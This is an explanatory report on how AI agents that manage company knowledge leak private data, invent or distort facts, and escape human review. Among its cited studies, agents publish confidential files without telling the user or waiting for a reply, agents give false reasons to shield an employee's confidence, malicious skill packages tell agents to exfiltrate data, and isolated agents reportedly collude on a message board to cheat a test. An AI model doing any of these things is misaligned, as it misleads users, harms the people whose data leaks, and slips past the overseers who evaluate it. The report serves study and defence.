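Zhao and Lin also found that agents did better when given a short checklist of the conditions to confirm, even though it did not reveal whether the conditions held. On 12 separate tasks with protected records, the checklist raised the pass rates of the four models tested from between 31% and 86% to at least 97%. This supports Bakal's idea of writing constraints into the knowledge items that agents read, but someone has to know the relevant condition in advance, and 12 tasks are not many. The 59.8% figure is also not an estimate of how often agents will fail in an ordinary office, because Zhao and Lin used models' earlier results to decide which of the 100 tasks to keep. They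 regard the agent's judgment as an addition to technical enforcement, which seems right, because an agent cannot read bank details too early if the search system withholds them until the verification record is marked "yes".

### Two permitted documents and one salary

An agent can reveal something that the reader was never meant to learn even when file permissions work as intended. At the retailer, department heads can see every department's monthly total for basic pay, because they plan budgets together. All staff can see the hiring calendar. Only the personnel office can open an individual's salary record.

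The support department's total was $61,400 in September and $67,900 in October. According to the calendar, Daniel Osei joined the department on October 1, and nobody else joined or left. The head of the warehouse asks the agent why support costs went up, and the agent does the obvious sum:

$67,900 − $61,400 = $6,500 a month, or $78,000 a year

The agent replies that costs rose because Osei joined on a salary of $78,000. The head of the warehouse could have opened everything the agent opened. To calculate the salary, the agent assumes that nobody in the department got a raise in October, but it can probably check that too if the company announces its pay reviews to all staff.

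People could always have worked out Osei's salary, but someone had to think of doing so and find both documents. An agent that gathers everything relevant to a question may work it out even when nobody wants to know it.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, distinguishes "inference", where a single response lets someone deduce a fact they have not seen, from "composition", where a disclosure emerges only from two or more responses. The reply about Osei is inference. It would be composition if a finance agent gave the two totals, a personnel agent gave the starting date, and the head of the warehouse did the subtraction. The survey concludes that controls on individual steps are least effective against composition, because each step looks harmless. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes a test of composition in which one agent holds a table linking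 ID numbers to names and another holds a table linking ID numbers to products. Neither table is sensitive, but an attacker who questions both agents can connect a person to a purchase and perhaps to an illness.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) divides an agent's authority into rights to access data, make inferences, use tools and take actions. Access control governs only the rights to data. The retailer gave its agent the right to read two documents but never considered what the agent might infer from them. Booth and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated and whether the user may see the result.

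There are several possible remedies, and all of them make the agent or the data less useful.

| Remedy | Effect on the example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Round payroll totals to the nearest $10,000 | The totals become $60,000 and $70,000, so the increase could be almost anything up to $20,000 | Department heads can't see smaller changes |
| Withhold a total if fewer than five people have joined or left since the last one | Hides the October figure | A small department may go a year without a total |
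| Forbid answers that combine payroll and hiring data | Blocks the agent's explanation | The budget question goes unanswered, and a reader can still ask two separate questions |
| Compare each answer with restricted records before sending it | Catches "$78,000" | The checking software needs access to every salary, and it may pass an answer that gives only the totals and the date |
| Keep track of what each reader has already received | Can catch the two-question version | The company stores everyone's questions, and still doesn't know what colleagues tell each other |

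If the retailer withheld only October's total, the head of the warehouse could still get the same $6,500 by subtracting September's total from November's. Forbidding combinations also requires someone to list the dangerous ones, and 20 kinds of document make 190 pairs, plus larger groups. For figures such as payroll, changing the published number is the most dependable remedy because it works whichever agent does the arithmetic. Where readers need exact figures, the company will have to rely on checking answers and accept that it will miss some leaks.

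The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be discreet. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, measured the drawbacks of doing so. In each of 125 simulated office tasks, the agent's sources normally contained four facts that the recipient needed and four that the agent should have withheld. The table gives the results for GPT-5.

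| Instruction | Cases with at least one improper disclosure | Needed facts conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Withhold sensitive information | 21.3% | 81.0% |
| Consider who is writing to whom, and whether each fact is appropriate | 22.1% | 84.9% |

Both instructions removed only about a fifth of the violations, and the recipients lost a good deal of information they needed. GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled when the simulated user made an ordinary request that listed relevant sources without checking them for sensitive material. GPT-5 is well behind current models, so the percentages are dated. The trade-off may last longer, because across the nine models in the study, those that conveyed more of the needed facts also tended to disclose more of the sensitive ones.

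### Agents that publish

An agent that can publish may disclose confidential information to the public, not just to one colleague. In November 2026 the data-security company Cyberhaven released a test of this risk. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) describes a simulated marketing department in which agents had to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. Their source material included board papers and customer data. Although the sensitive documents were marked as confidential, confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs.

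Cyberhaven tested five models. 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists them as DeepSeek, Kimi K3, Qwen, Claude and GPT-6.1. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, disclosed confidential information in 57 of their 60 runs and made entire confidential files public in 16. The closed models, Claude and GPT-6.1, disclosed confidential information in 30 of their 40 runs. Agents often published material they had recognized as confidential.

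The agents could ask a simulated user for permission, and the user always told them to use their own judgment. In 69 of the 87 disclosures, the agent never mentioned the disclosed material to the user. In 54, it published before receiving any reply from the user. A human in the loop can't help much if the agent chooses what to mention and doesn't have to wait for an answer.

Cyberhaven sells software that protects company data, so it benefits from alarming results, although it left its own product out of the test. The researchers scored the runs automatically. Human reviewers checked 29 of them, confirmed a disclosure in every one, and agreed with the exact classification in 26. The test covered one task in one invented company, where the agent could release information to the public with no safeguard in between. The 87% figure therefore applies to that setup and is weak evidence of how often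 agents leak elsewhere.

It is still a good argument for separating permission to read from permission to publish. At the retailer, the same mistake would put a customer's name in a draft, where Penney could notice it. The separation also helps against malicious add-ons. 商傳媒 reports that another security company, OX Security, surveyed software components, including Agent Skills packages. Of the packages it flagged as suspect, 44% instructed agents to send data outside.

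Government researchers with no commercial stake have found similar failures. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), working for the AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore, tested three unnamed models on 12 routine tasks in which nobody attacked the agents. One task was to write public help articles from support records and an internal wiki, much as the retailer's agent does. Each institute built its own simulated workplace and ran every task ten times per model. Agents did everything correctly and safely in 15% to 58% of runs, depending on the model, the tasks and the workplace.

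The agents met at least 80% of the individual safety criteria overall, so most failed runs contained a few slips rather than wholesale disclosure. But agents could do a task correctly and still disclose what they shouldn't. In one task, a pushy customer with a delayed laptop order demands the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's runs of this task, two of the models met every correctness criterion but had a safety failure in every run. The third model was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs of the tasks that Singapore had designed, but in only 60% of its completed runs of Korea's tasks. An organization that chooses a model based on one confidentiality test could therefore badly misjudge its safety.

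Leaks have also occurred outside simulations. In October, Ferreira (2026) reported that AI agents had inadvertently leaked more than 13,000 internal screenshots from 300 organizations, including Fortune 500 companies and a leading AI laboratory.

### Collecting what workers know

So far the agents have worked from existing material. But much of what an organization would like to store is tacit knowledge, which software can now try to capture by recording meetings, logging on-screen activity and interviewing experts. Employers have reasonable motives for this. A specialist may be about to retire, or new recruits may keep interrupting the same two colleagues. Recording also spares experts from writing manuals.

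The workers may see it differently. A support clerk whose way of calming angry customers becomes an agent's script is easier to replace, and she probably gets no extra pay. A screen log collected to teach an agent can also show her manager how fast she works. She can usually take her skill to another job. English law, for example, distinguishes an employer's trade secrets from an employee's general skill and knowledge. But her old employer keeps the script, and the agent can go on using it.

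Recordings and old files also contain things that nobody offered as company knowledge. In one of Baek and colleagues' tasks, an agent uses the files of two new employees' predecessors to prepare them for their jobs. The files contain useful handover notes, but also personal passwords, health information and a key to a software service, which the agent must keep out of the welcome emails it writes.

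Private messages are harder still, because an agent may have to act on a confidence without revealing it. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had agents divide a project on behalf of four simulated employees, whose private messages the agents could read. Two of the employees had told friends that they wanted to avoid the same colleague because of repeated harassment. One of them would have to work with him, and another agent kept demanding reasons. Without any instruction about confidentiality, 71% of the agents built on open-weight models revealed the preference. A general instruction reduced this to 29%, and a strong, specific one to 1%.

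The secrecy often led to deception. In the main version of the test, which used the general instruction, 135 of 140 such agents tried to keep their employee away from the colleague, and 107 of them gave false or misleading reasons. Some said that their employee was better suited to the other task when the messages showed the opposite. Most runs ended without a valid division of work. A knowledge agent that later reads the discussion could record such an excuse as a fact about an employee's qualifications.

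Privacy law limits this kind of collection, but the limits vary widely between countries. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a legal basis and a stated purpose, and may collect only what that purpose requires. An employee's consent is rarely a sound basis, because someone who depends on the employer for a salary can't easily refuse. In December 2024 the French regulator, CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring, which included using software to log inactivity and take regular screenshots of employees' computers to measure working time and productivity. An employer that logs screens to teach an agent has a different purpose, but it must also show that a less intrusive method would not work.

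US federal law generally allows a recording if one participant consents, whereas California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in federal court in California in August 2025, the plaintiff alleges that Otter's meeting assistant recorded him although he had no account with the company, and that Otter used such recordings to train its software. These are allegations, but they illustrate the weakness of letting whoever invites the recorder consent for everyone in the meeting.

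An interview is usually a better way to collect an expert's knowledge than a recorder that is always on. The expert knows when the interview starts and what it is for. She can remove things from the transcript before the agent drafts anything, and the company can bar her manager from reading the transcript. Deleting the full recording afterwards protects her further, but it destroys the source the finished article should cite, so the company should keep the passages she approved.

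This takes up an expert's time and misses the habits she can't put into words, some of which a screen log might have recorded. But people with a question mostly turn to a colleague they trust. If they become guarded because an agent reads every channel, the organization could lose more knowledge than the agent collects.

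## How does knowledge go wrong when agents write and share it?

An agent can stay within its permissions at every step and still write something false. The retailer's article KB-214 now correctly lists a return period of 45 days for online orders and 30 days for shop purchases. The agent that maintains the article, or another agent that uses it, could introduce an error in at least seven ways, and a safeguard against one often doesn't work against another.

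| What goes wrong | How it might affect KB-214 | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The article cites a clause that isn't in the terms of sale | A link from each claim to its source, and a check that the source supports it |
| Lost qualification | "Customers have 45 days" | Comparing the draft with its source, condition by condition |
| Outdated item | The chat agent quotes the 30-day limit from version 7 | Expiry dates, and alerts when a source changes |
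| Merged claims | "Customers have 30 to 45 days" | Separate entries until someone settles the conflict |
| Loss through rewriting | After several tidy-ups, the sentence on shop purchases is gone | Small edits in place of full rewrites |
| Recycled output | An agent "confirms" the article from chat replies that quoted it | Independent corroboration |
| Planted content | A stranger's ticket states a false policy, which the agent adopts | A list of approved sources |

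The broadest measurement of such errors comes from journalism. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers to questions about the news. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), ahead of inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, since 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with 24% or less for each of the other assistants.

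The testers asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which is a bit like asking an agent to answer from its employer's documents. But news changes faster than a refund policy, and the assistants were free products from mid-2025, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of error an office agent might make than to how often it would make them.

### Invented facts and citations

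Citations have a predictable form, so a language model can write one for a document that does not exist, and early models often did. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts a test in which Walters and Wilder checked 636 references from short literature reviews. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%, often by attaching a real author's name to a made-up title.

Models that search the web do better, but they still invent some links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten such systems gave. They counted a link as invented if it failed to open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of the page. By this measure, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their links. "Deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write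 long reports, invented 10.7% as a group, compared with 4.8% for models that search once. But the group had only two members, and Google's agent invented 13.3% of its links while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, so a longer search doesn't necessarily lead to more invented links.

Without a search tool, models again invent references. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares open-weight models from 2026 with their 2025 predecessors, all working without internet access. In each of the four pairs, the newer model gave more invented references per answer, mainly because it cited much more. The share of references that were fake roughly doubled for DeepSeek (10.2% to 20.1%) but fell for the largest Qwen model (22.2% to 14.7%). *ResearchMath-14K* conjectures that training with a search engine taught these models to cite routinely, and that they keep doing so when they cannot search. An agent whose search fails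 should therefore stop and report the failure instead of writing the article.

Good models now invent very little when they are given the right document. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing in 75 instances, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano invented or distorted something in seven and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two. With only 75 instances, the true error rate for the first two models could still be as high as about 4%, but invention has probably shrunk more than any other problem in this section.

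One safeguard is to link each claim to its source and use a program to test the link. Rao and colleagues gave three models such a program and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the program could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, and by a separate count, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were probably invented. GPT-5 nano ran the same check but kept proposing links that had failed it.

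A citation's link can also work but lead to a source that doesn't support the claim. In the EBU study, ChatGPT cited Wikipedia's article on Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, for a statement about Pope Francis. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12% had a significant problem with them. Perplexity, for example, changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. Ordinary software can catch an altered quotation by searching the source for the exact words. To check a paraphrase, a person or an AI model has to read the source, which is much easier if the citation points to the relevant passage rather than the whole document.

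### Qualifications lost in summary

The words that limit a claim are easy to drop from a summary because the sentence still reads well without them. For example, "Customers have 45 days" is shorter than the full rule and is correct for nearly every customer who shops online.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries with their originals and looked for claims that had become broader. The summaries came from ten models, the newest of which were tested in March 2025. A summary might drop the group or quantity that a result applied to, put a past result into the present tense, or turn a finding into a recommendation. For example, one original reported that two specific weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. LLaMA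 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option".

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries by experts. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

Most models made more broad generalizations when asked for accuracy. The next table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad generalization, minus the 20 abstracts that already contained one.

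| Model | Plain request | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |

Peters and Chin-Yee only guess at why the instruction backfired. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, worked better. The odds of a broad generalization were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

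Some of these changes are harmless. The study counts "bariatric surgery is associated with" fewer cancers as broader than "was associated with", a change many readers would accept. The models are also old now. However, *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may overuse unqualified general statements because they rate such statements as more credible than people do, and this may remain true of newer models.

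Agents leave out the exceptions to rules in the same way. The consumer organization Which? found that Copilot wrongly told travelers they were always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight. In the 2026 test *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of them. Several chatbots presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four.

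Sometimes the text an agent summarizes already lacks important qualifications. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a language model to rate how strongly the main result was stated in about 14,000 articles from eight journals. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section, so an agent that reads only the abstracts would see a stronger claim. The study used only one model and did not compare its ratings with human judgment, because the aim was to learn how a model would read the text. An agent that reads only the executive summaries of a company's reports may have the same problem.

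Summarizing speech can also remove signs of uncertainty. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examines summaries of Japanese YouTube videos, which tended to lose conversational hedges while formal hedges increased slightly. In a summary of an interview with an expert who is about to retire, "I think it's usually the valve, but don't hold me to that" could easily become "The valve is the usual cause."

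The safeguard is to compare the draft with its source one condition at a time. Giving conditions their own fields, as the Corporate Language Model's structured forms do, helps because an empty "sales channel" field is easier to notice than a missing phrase. No trial seems to have shown how well this works. Software may also struggle with the comparison. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of test cases based on the work of Korean courts, includes a summary that reports a ruling correctly but omits the reasoning behind it. Experts rejected the summary, but the model Qwen3.5-9B accepted it. This is only one case with a small model, but it illustrates the difficulty of detecting an omission when every sentence in a summary is correct.

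### Outdated facts and merged ones

An experienced clerk who reads "30 days" may remember that the rule changed in September, but an agent has only the page to go on, unless something marks it as old. In May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis died, testers in the EBU study asked who the pope was, and ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all answered Francis. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same reply. Copilot also relied on a 2006 article to tell a BBC tester that a bird flu vaccine trial was underway in Oxford.

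A source link doesn't help here, and it may do harm by making the reply look checked. Errors do more harm when the agent acts on what it reads. KMWorld's *The Deterministic Delusion*, an opinion column for knowledge managers, warns that agents will "confidently execute" actions based on bad stored content. A chat agent using the old KB-214 misinforms an online customer on day 40, whereas an agent with authority over refunds denies her a refund.

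Expiry dates solve only part of this problem. KB-214 is reviewed every six months. If the terms of sale changed the day after a review and nothing else prompted a correction, the article would be wrong for almost six months. If changes happen at random times, the average delay is three months. An alert that flags the article whenever the legal department edits the terms reduces the delay to the time Ruth Penney takes to deal with it. The case for both measures rests on common sense rather than experiments.

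Chatbots can pick up a correction once somebody publishes it where a search can find it. In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and logged 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, but others kept repeating the error.

An agent can also mislead readers by combining old and new facts. Yle's journalists noticed that the assistants in the EBU study blended articles from different dates into one misleading account. When the assistants were asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, 47% of their answers had a significant problem, not counting sourcing problems. The death toll from an earthquake rises for days, so many of the conflicting figures were probably right when first reported.

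An agent can also combine two true, compatible statements into a false one. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting such errors, gives the example of a bank that expanded its equities desk in London and opened a fixed-income operation in Frankfurt. A careless summary might say that the bank expanded its equities and fixed-income operations in London and Frankfurt. A simple citation check could pass this sentence, because both sources are real and each supports part of it. ChatGPT probably made a similar error when it quoted Justin Trudeau as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had called them "a very stupid thing to do", and "trade war" seems to have come from news reports that paraphrased him.

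CANNBot-CAKE keeps conflicting claims in separate entries, which should prevent false mergers, but nobody appears to have measured how many errors this prevents.

### Detail lost in rewriting

Articles and agents' notes rarely stay as first written. An agent shortens them, merges them and brings them into line with a new template. Suppose that each rewrite keeps a given caveat with probability 0.95, independently of the rewrites before it. The probability that the caveat survives ten rewrites is then

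0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

An article with three such caveats has only about a 21% chance of keeping all of them. A single caveat would have a 95% chance of surviving ten rewrites only if each rewrite kept it about 99.5% of the time.

The 0.95 survival rate and independence are both assumptions. The same model probably drops the same sort of caveat each time. Suppose half of the caveats always survive and the other half survive each rewrite with probability 0.90. The average for the first rewrite is still 0.95, but after ten rewrites about 67% of caveats remain, compared with 60% if all of them had a 0.95 chance each time. Fewer caveats disappear, but all the losses come from the vulnerable half. If the model treats exceptions for small groups of customers as clutter, it will remove them from many articles.

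The loss can also be sudden. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes an agent that carried out tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and rewrote all its notes after each one. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model compressed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it would have been without any notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. This is a single case from one note-keeping method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, but the risk exists wherever a model is allowed to replace a whole document in one step.

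The proposed alternative, ACE, stores notes as separate entries, each with an identifier and counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. After a task, the model reviews what happened and proposes a few new entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the notes, so the model never rewrites the rest. A later step removes near-duplicate entries.

Zhang and colleagues tested these incremental edits by running ACE with and without them, using DeepSeek-V3.1. On the standard AppWorld tasks, the average of two completion scores was 53.3% with no notes, 56.9% with notes that the model rewrote in full, and 70.3% with incremental edits. This is good evidence for the safeguard, although the test measured task success, not whether caveats survived. Removing near-duplicates could cause errors in a store of policies, because software that compares meanings might treat "45 days for online orders"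 and "30 days for shop purchases" as duplicates.

Another protection is to write each new version from the original source rather than from the previous version. If the agent drops a caveat in version 9, the caveat still has a 95% chance of appearing in version 10. However, the agent has to reread the terms of sale and any other sources for the article each time.

### Recycled output and planted content

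A customer asks the retailer's chat agent whether she can return an opened blender. No article covers the question, so the agent guesses that she can. The company files the transcript. A month later, the support-knowledge agent finds the transcript and drafts an article on opened appliances. A third agent, asked to check the draft, searches the company's records, finds the same transcript and reports that the evidence supports the draft, even though the only evidence is the chat agent's guess.

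People also build such chains of citations. In the EBU study, Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to Wikipedia, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article. The claim seemed to have several sources, but it depended on that one article, which a reader without a subscription could not check.

Nobody appears to have measured how often agents' output contaminates a company's knowledge store in this way. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who had models label figures in financial reports and take notes as they worked. Some of the notes were based on the models' own unchecked answers.

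| Notes the model used | DeepSeek-V3.1 accuracy | GPT-5.1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| From unchecked answers, by Dynamic Cheatsheet | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| From unchecked answers, by ACE | 67.3% | 75.2% |
| From answers checked against the correct ones, by ACE | 76.7% | No result |

DeepSeek-V3.1 did worse with unchecked notes than with no notes. With GPT-5.1, a stronger model, ACE's unchecked notes did no harm, but Dynamic Cheatsheet's still did. The harm also depended on the task. In a second financial test, which involved calculation, ACE's unchecked notes raised DeepSeek-V3.1's score by 11 percentage points.

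A store can tolerate some bad entries if the rest are sound. When Zhang and colleagues added a harmful lesson at every fifth step of the labeling task, accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%. When they added one at every step, accuracy fell to 66.7%, below the score without notes.

The safeguard is to check what agents write against independent sources. The store should mark anything an agent wrote, and an agent looking for evidence should trace each item back to an origin outside the store. The retailer already applies one version of this rule when it ignores tickets that staff resolved by following KB-214. For the blender, the origin would have to be the terms of sale or a person with the authority to decide. The experiments with financial reports support checking notes against correct answers, but no one seems to have tested tracing origins in a working store.

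Outsiders may also plant false content where agents will read it. In a test reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026), chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda, but AI summaries above search results did worse. A month later, the press-freedom group RSF found AI systems still passing on material from banned Russian outlets (Euronews, *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds*, 2026). This finding is a reason to use approved source lists, but it doesn't show whether they work.

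### Which problems have shrunk

The EBU study includes a rare comparison over time. The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024, and its journalists compared 362 answers from that test with 237 new ones.

| Significant problem | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion not distinguished from fact | 12% | 3% |

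The first round also used paid versions of three assistants, while the second used only free ones, so the true improvement may have been larger. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. No new round had replaced the 2025 figures by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited them.

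Other results from 2026 suggest that AI models have improved more at stating facts than at exercising judgment about them. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the second International AI Safety Report, published in February, which found that factual recall had improved but that leading models gave confident wrong answers "at significant rates". *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgment. In Full Fact's daily test, many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, but outdated facts and missing exceptions kept recurring.

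Most of the models with published error rates are at least a generation old, so current models may well have lower rates. But a better model still can't tell that a page is out of date if nothing in the store shows it, and it can do little about missing exceptions if the agent has only a summary to work from.

### How one error reaches many agents

In a shared store, an error in KB-214 reaches every agent at once, but so does its correction, saved copies aside.

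Chains of summaries are harder to repair. Suppose one agent summarizes the terms of sale, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third answers customers from the briefing. If each step has a 0.95 chance of preserving the exception for shop purchases, the exception reaches the customer with probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. If either of the first two agents drops it, the third can't tell from the briefing that anything is missing. Passing along a link to the terms at least lets the third agent open them itself.

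Agents can also share information outside approved channels. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a test, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and one of its investigators, Greenblatt (2026).

Once an error has spread, the agents that repeat it will appear to confirm one another. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether customers can return opened blenders, with even odds at the start and sources that are right 80% of the time. One source that answers yes makes yes 80% likely, or odds of 4 to 1. Three independent sources that agree multiply the odds:

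4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%

If three agents have all read the same article, their agreement adds no evidence, and the figure stays at 80%. The company should therefore count the original sources rather than the agents that agree. The KMWorld column describes a similar mistake about people, in which a vendor's product ranked those who had uploaded the most documents on a subject as the organization's top experts.

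Using a different model for the second opinion helps with some errors. In the study of papers on microbes and cancer, the two smaller models' inventions never overlapped, so each model might have caught the other's. But all four models tended to leave out the same things, and each omitted something that was in the experts' answers in 64 to 68 of the 75 instances. Many of these omissions may have been trivial. Still, if one model drops the exception for shop purchases, a second model may well approve the result.

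## When does human review catch the errors?

Most organizations count on a person to catch an agent's mistakes. At the retailer, that person is Ruth Penney, and managers elsewhere describe similar arrangements. For *Dancing with the algorithm*, Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis (2026) emailed ten open questions to managers at large Italian organizations and analyzed 122 replies from senior professionals who use AI in their decisions. They then discussed the results with two focus groups, one of five academics and one of five senior managers.

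They divide a decision into four phases. For KB-214, these might be:

- Frame: Penney decides what the agent should find out and which sources count.
- Evaluate: she compares the draft with the terms of sale and with what her staff know.
- Commit: she approves or rejects the draft and records why.
- Enact: the article goes out, she watches the results, and what she learns shapes what the agent collects next.

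In this model, AI contributes most to the first two phases, gathering and sorting, while human judgment matters most in the last two. But software can settle a question early by filtering what the manager sees. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis recommend "epistemic friction", meaning "structured resistance, challenge and recalibration of AI outputs". A team might define the problem before anyone consults the AI, log its reasons for rejecting suggestions, or have a second group interpret the same output separately. One manager reported getting the best insights when "the logic doesn't sit right".

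The replies show what managers report doing, and few people say that they approve decisions without checking them. Nobody measured whether friction made the managers' decisions more accurate. Only about a tenth of the managers invited took part, and 88% of participants had advanced experience with AI. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis warn of "symbolic autonomy", in which managers keep the formal last word while their real influence shrinks.

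### Five ways to arrange review

What a reviewer can catch depends partly on what she sees, and when.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can change | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every item | Each draft, before anyone relies on it | Can edit, approve or reject any draft | Drafts pile up and approval becomes a habit |
| Approval above a risk threshold | Only the drafts rated as risky | Can edit, approve or reject those drafts | A serious change gets a low rating |
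| Sampling after publication | A random selection of published items | Can correct or withdraw an item, or restrict the agent | Most errors fall outside the sample, and readers may already have used the rest |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | The agent's activity, or alerts about it | Can pause the agent or undo its work | The error looks like ordinary work |
| Review by the people who use the item | The published item, when they need it | Can usually only report a problem | Readers don't recognize the error, or they benefit from it |

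Approving every item gives the reviewer the most power, but she may be judging a summary without seeing its evidence. *The invisible hand of generative AI* (Cristofaro, Bañón-Gomis and Giardino, 2026) draws on written answers from managers of 120 smaller Italian firms. It concludes that AI summaries and rankings can hide caveats, dissent and counterevidence, leaving managers with a coherent text but no way to reconstruct how the system chose its evidence. If Penney sees only the sentence "Customers have 45 days", she has to remember the exception for shop purchases herself.

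A risk threshold saves her time if the rating is right. The retailer should base the rating on what the item affects, such as money or legal rights, rather than on the size of the edit, and should be wary of relying on the agent's own confidence. Medicine offers a related warning about selective prediction, in which an AI system withholds its advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, the cases in which people miss something that is there.

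Sampling is better at measuring errors than at catching them. Suppose the agent publishes 400 changes a month, 8 of them wrong, and staff check 20 at random. Each wrong change has a 5% chance of being checked, and the chance of catching any of the eight is only about one in three. But if staff carefully check 150 random changes over several months and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 2%, which is useful to know before giving the agent more freedom.

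Experienced users seem to prefer monitoring to constant approval. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes usage data in which experienced users of the coding agent let it work longer without approving each step, but interrupted it more often. According to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial summary of the same study, automatic approval rose from 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced, and the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%. These figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Errors may also be harder to notice in a help article than in code, because a false article looks just like a true one, while a faulty program may stop working.

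Readers can catch errors that no manager would notice, because they apply the article to real cases. But they report some errors much more readily than others. A shop customer who wrongly gets 45 days has no reason to complain, and an online customer who wrongly gets 30 days may believe it. Nobody appears to have measured how many of an agent's errors readers report, or how many a company finds by sampling. The experiments focus on people who check an item before accepting it.

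### How many errors reviewers catch

The largest of these experiments gave people everything they needed to find the errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures. Each screen showed a figure supposedly extracted by AI, the company table it came from, and the rules for a valid answer. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

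| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that breaks the definition in the rules | 31% |

An article that gives shop customers the online limit resembles the second kind of error. An article that treats an online order collected from a shop as a shop purchase is closer to the third kind. Even if every number in it appeared in the terms of sale, the reviewer would still have to understand what the terms mean by a purchase. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. People who were skeptical of AI did better than people who liked it, mainly because they let fewer errors through.

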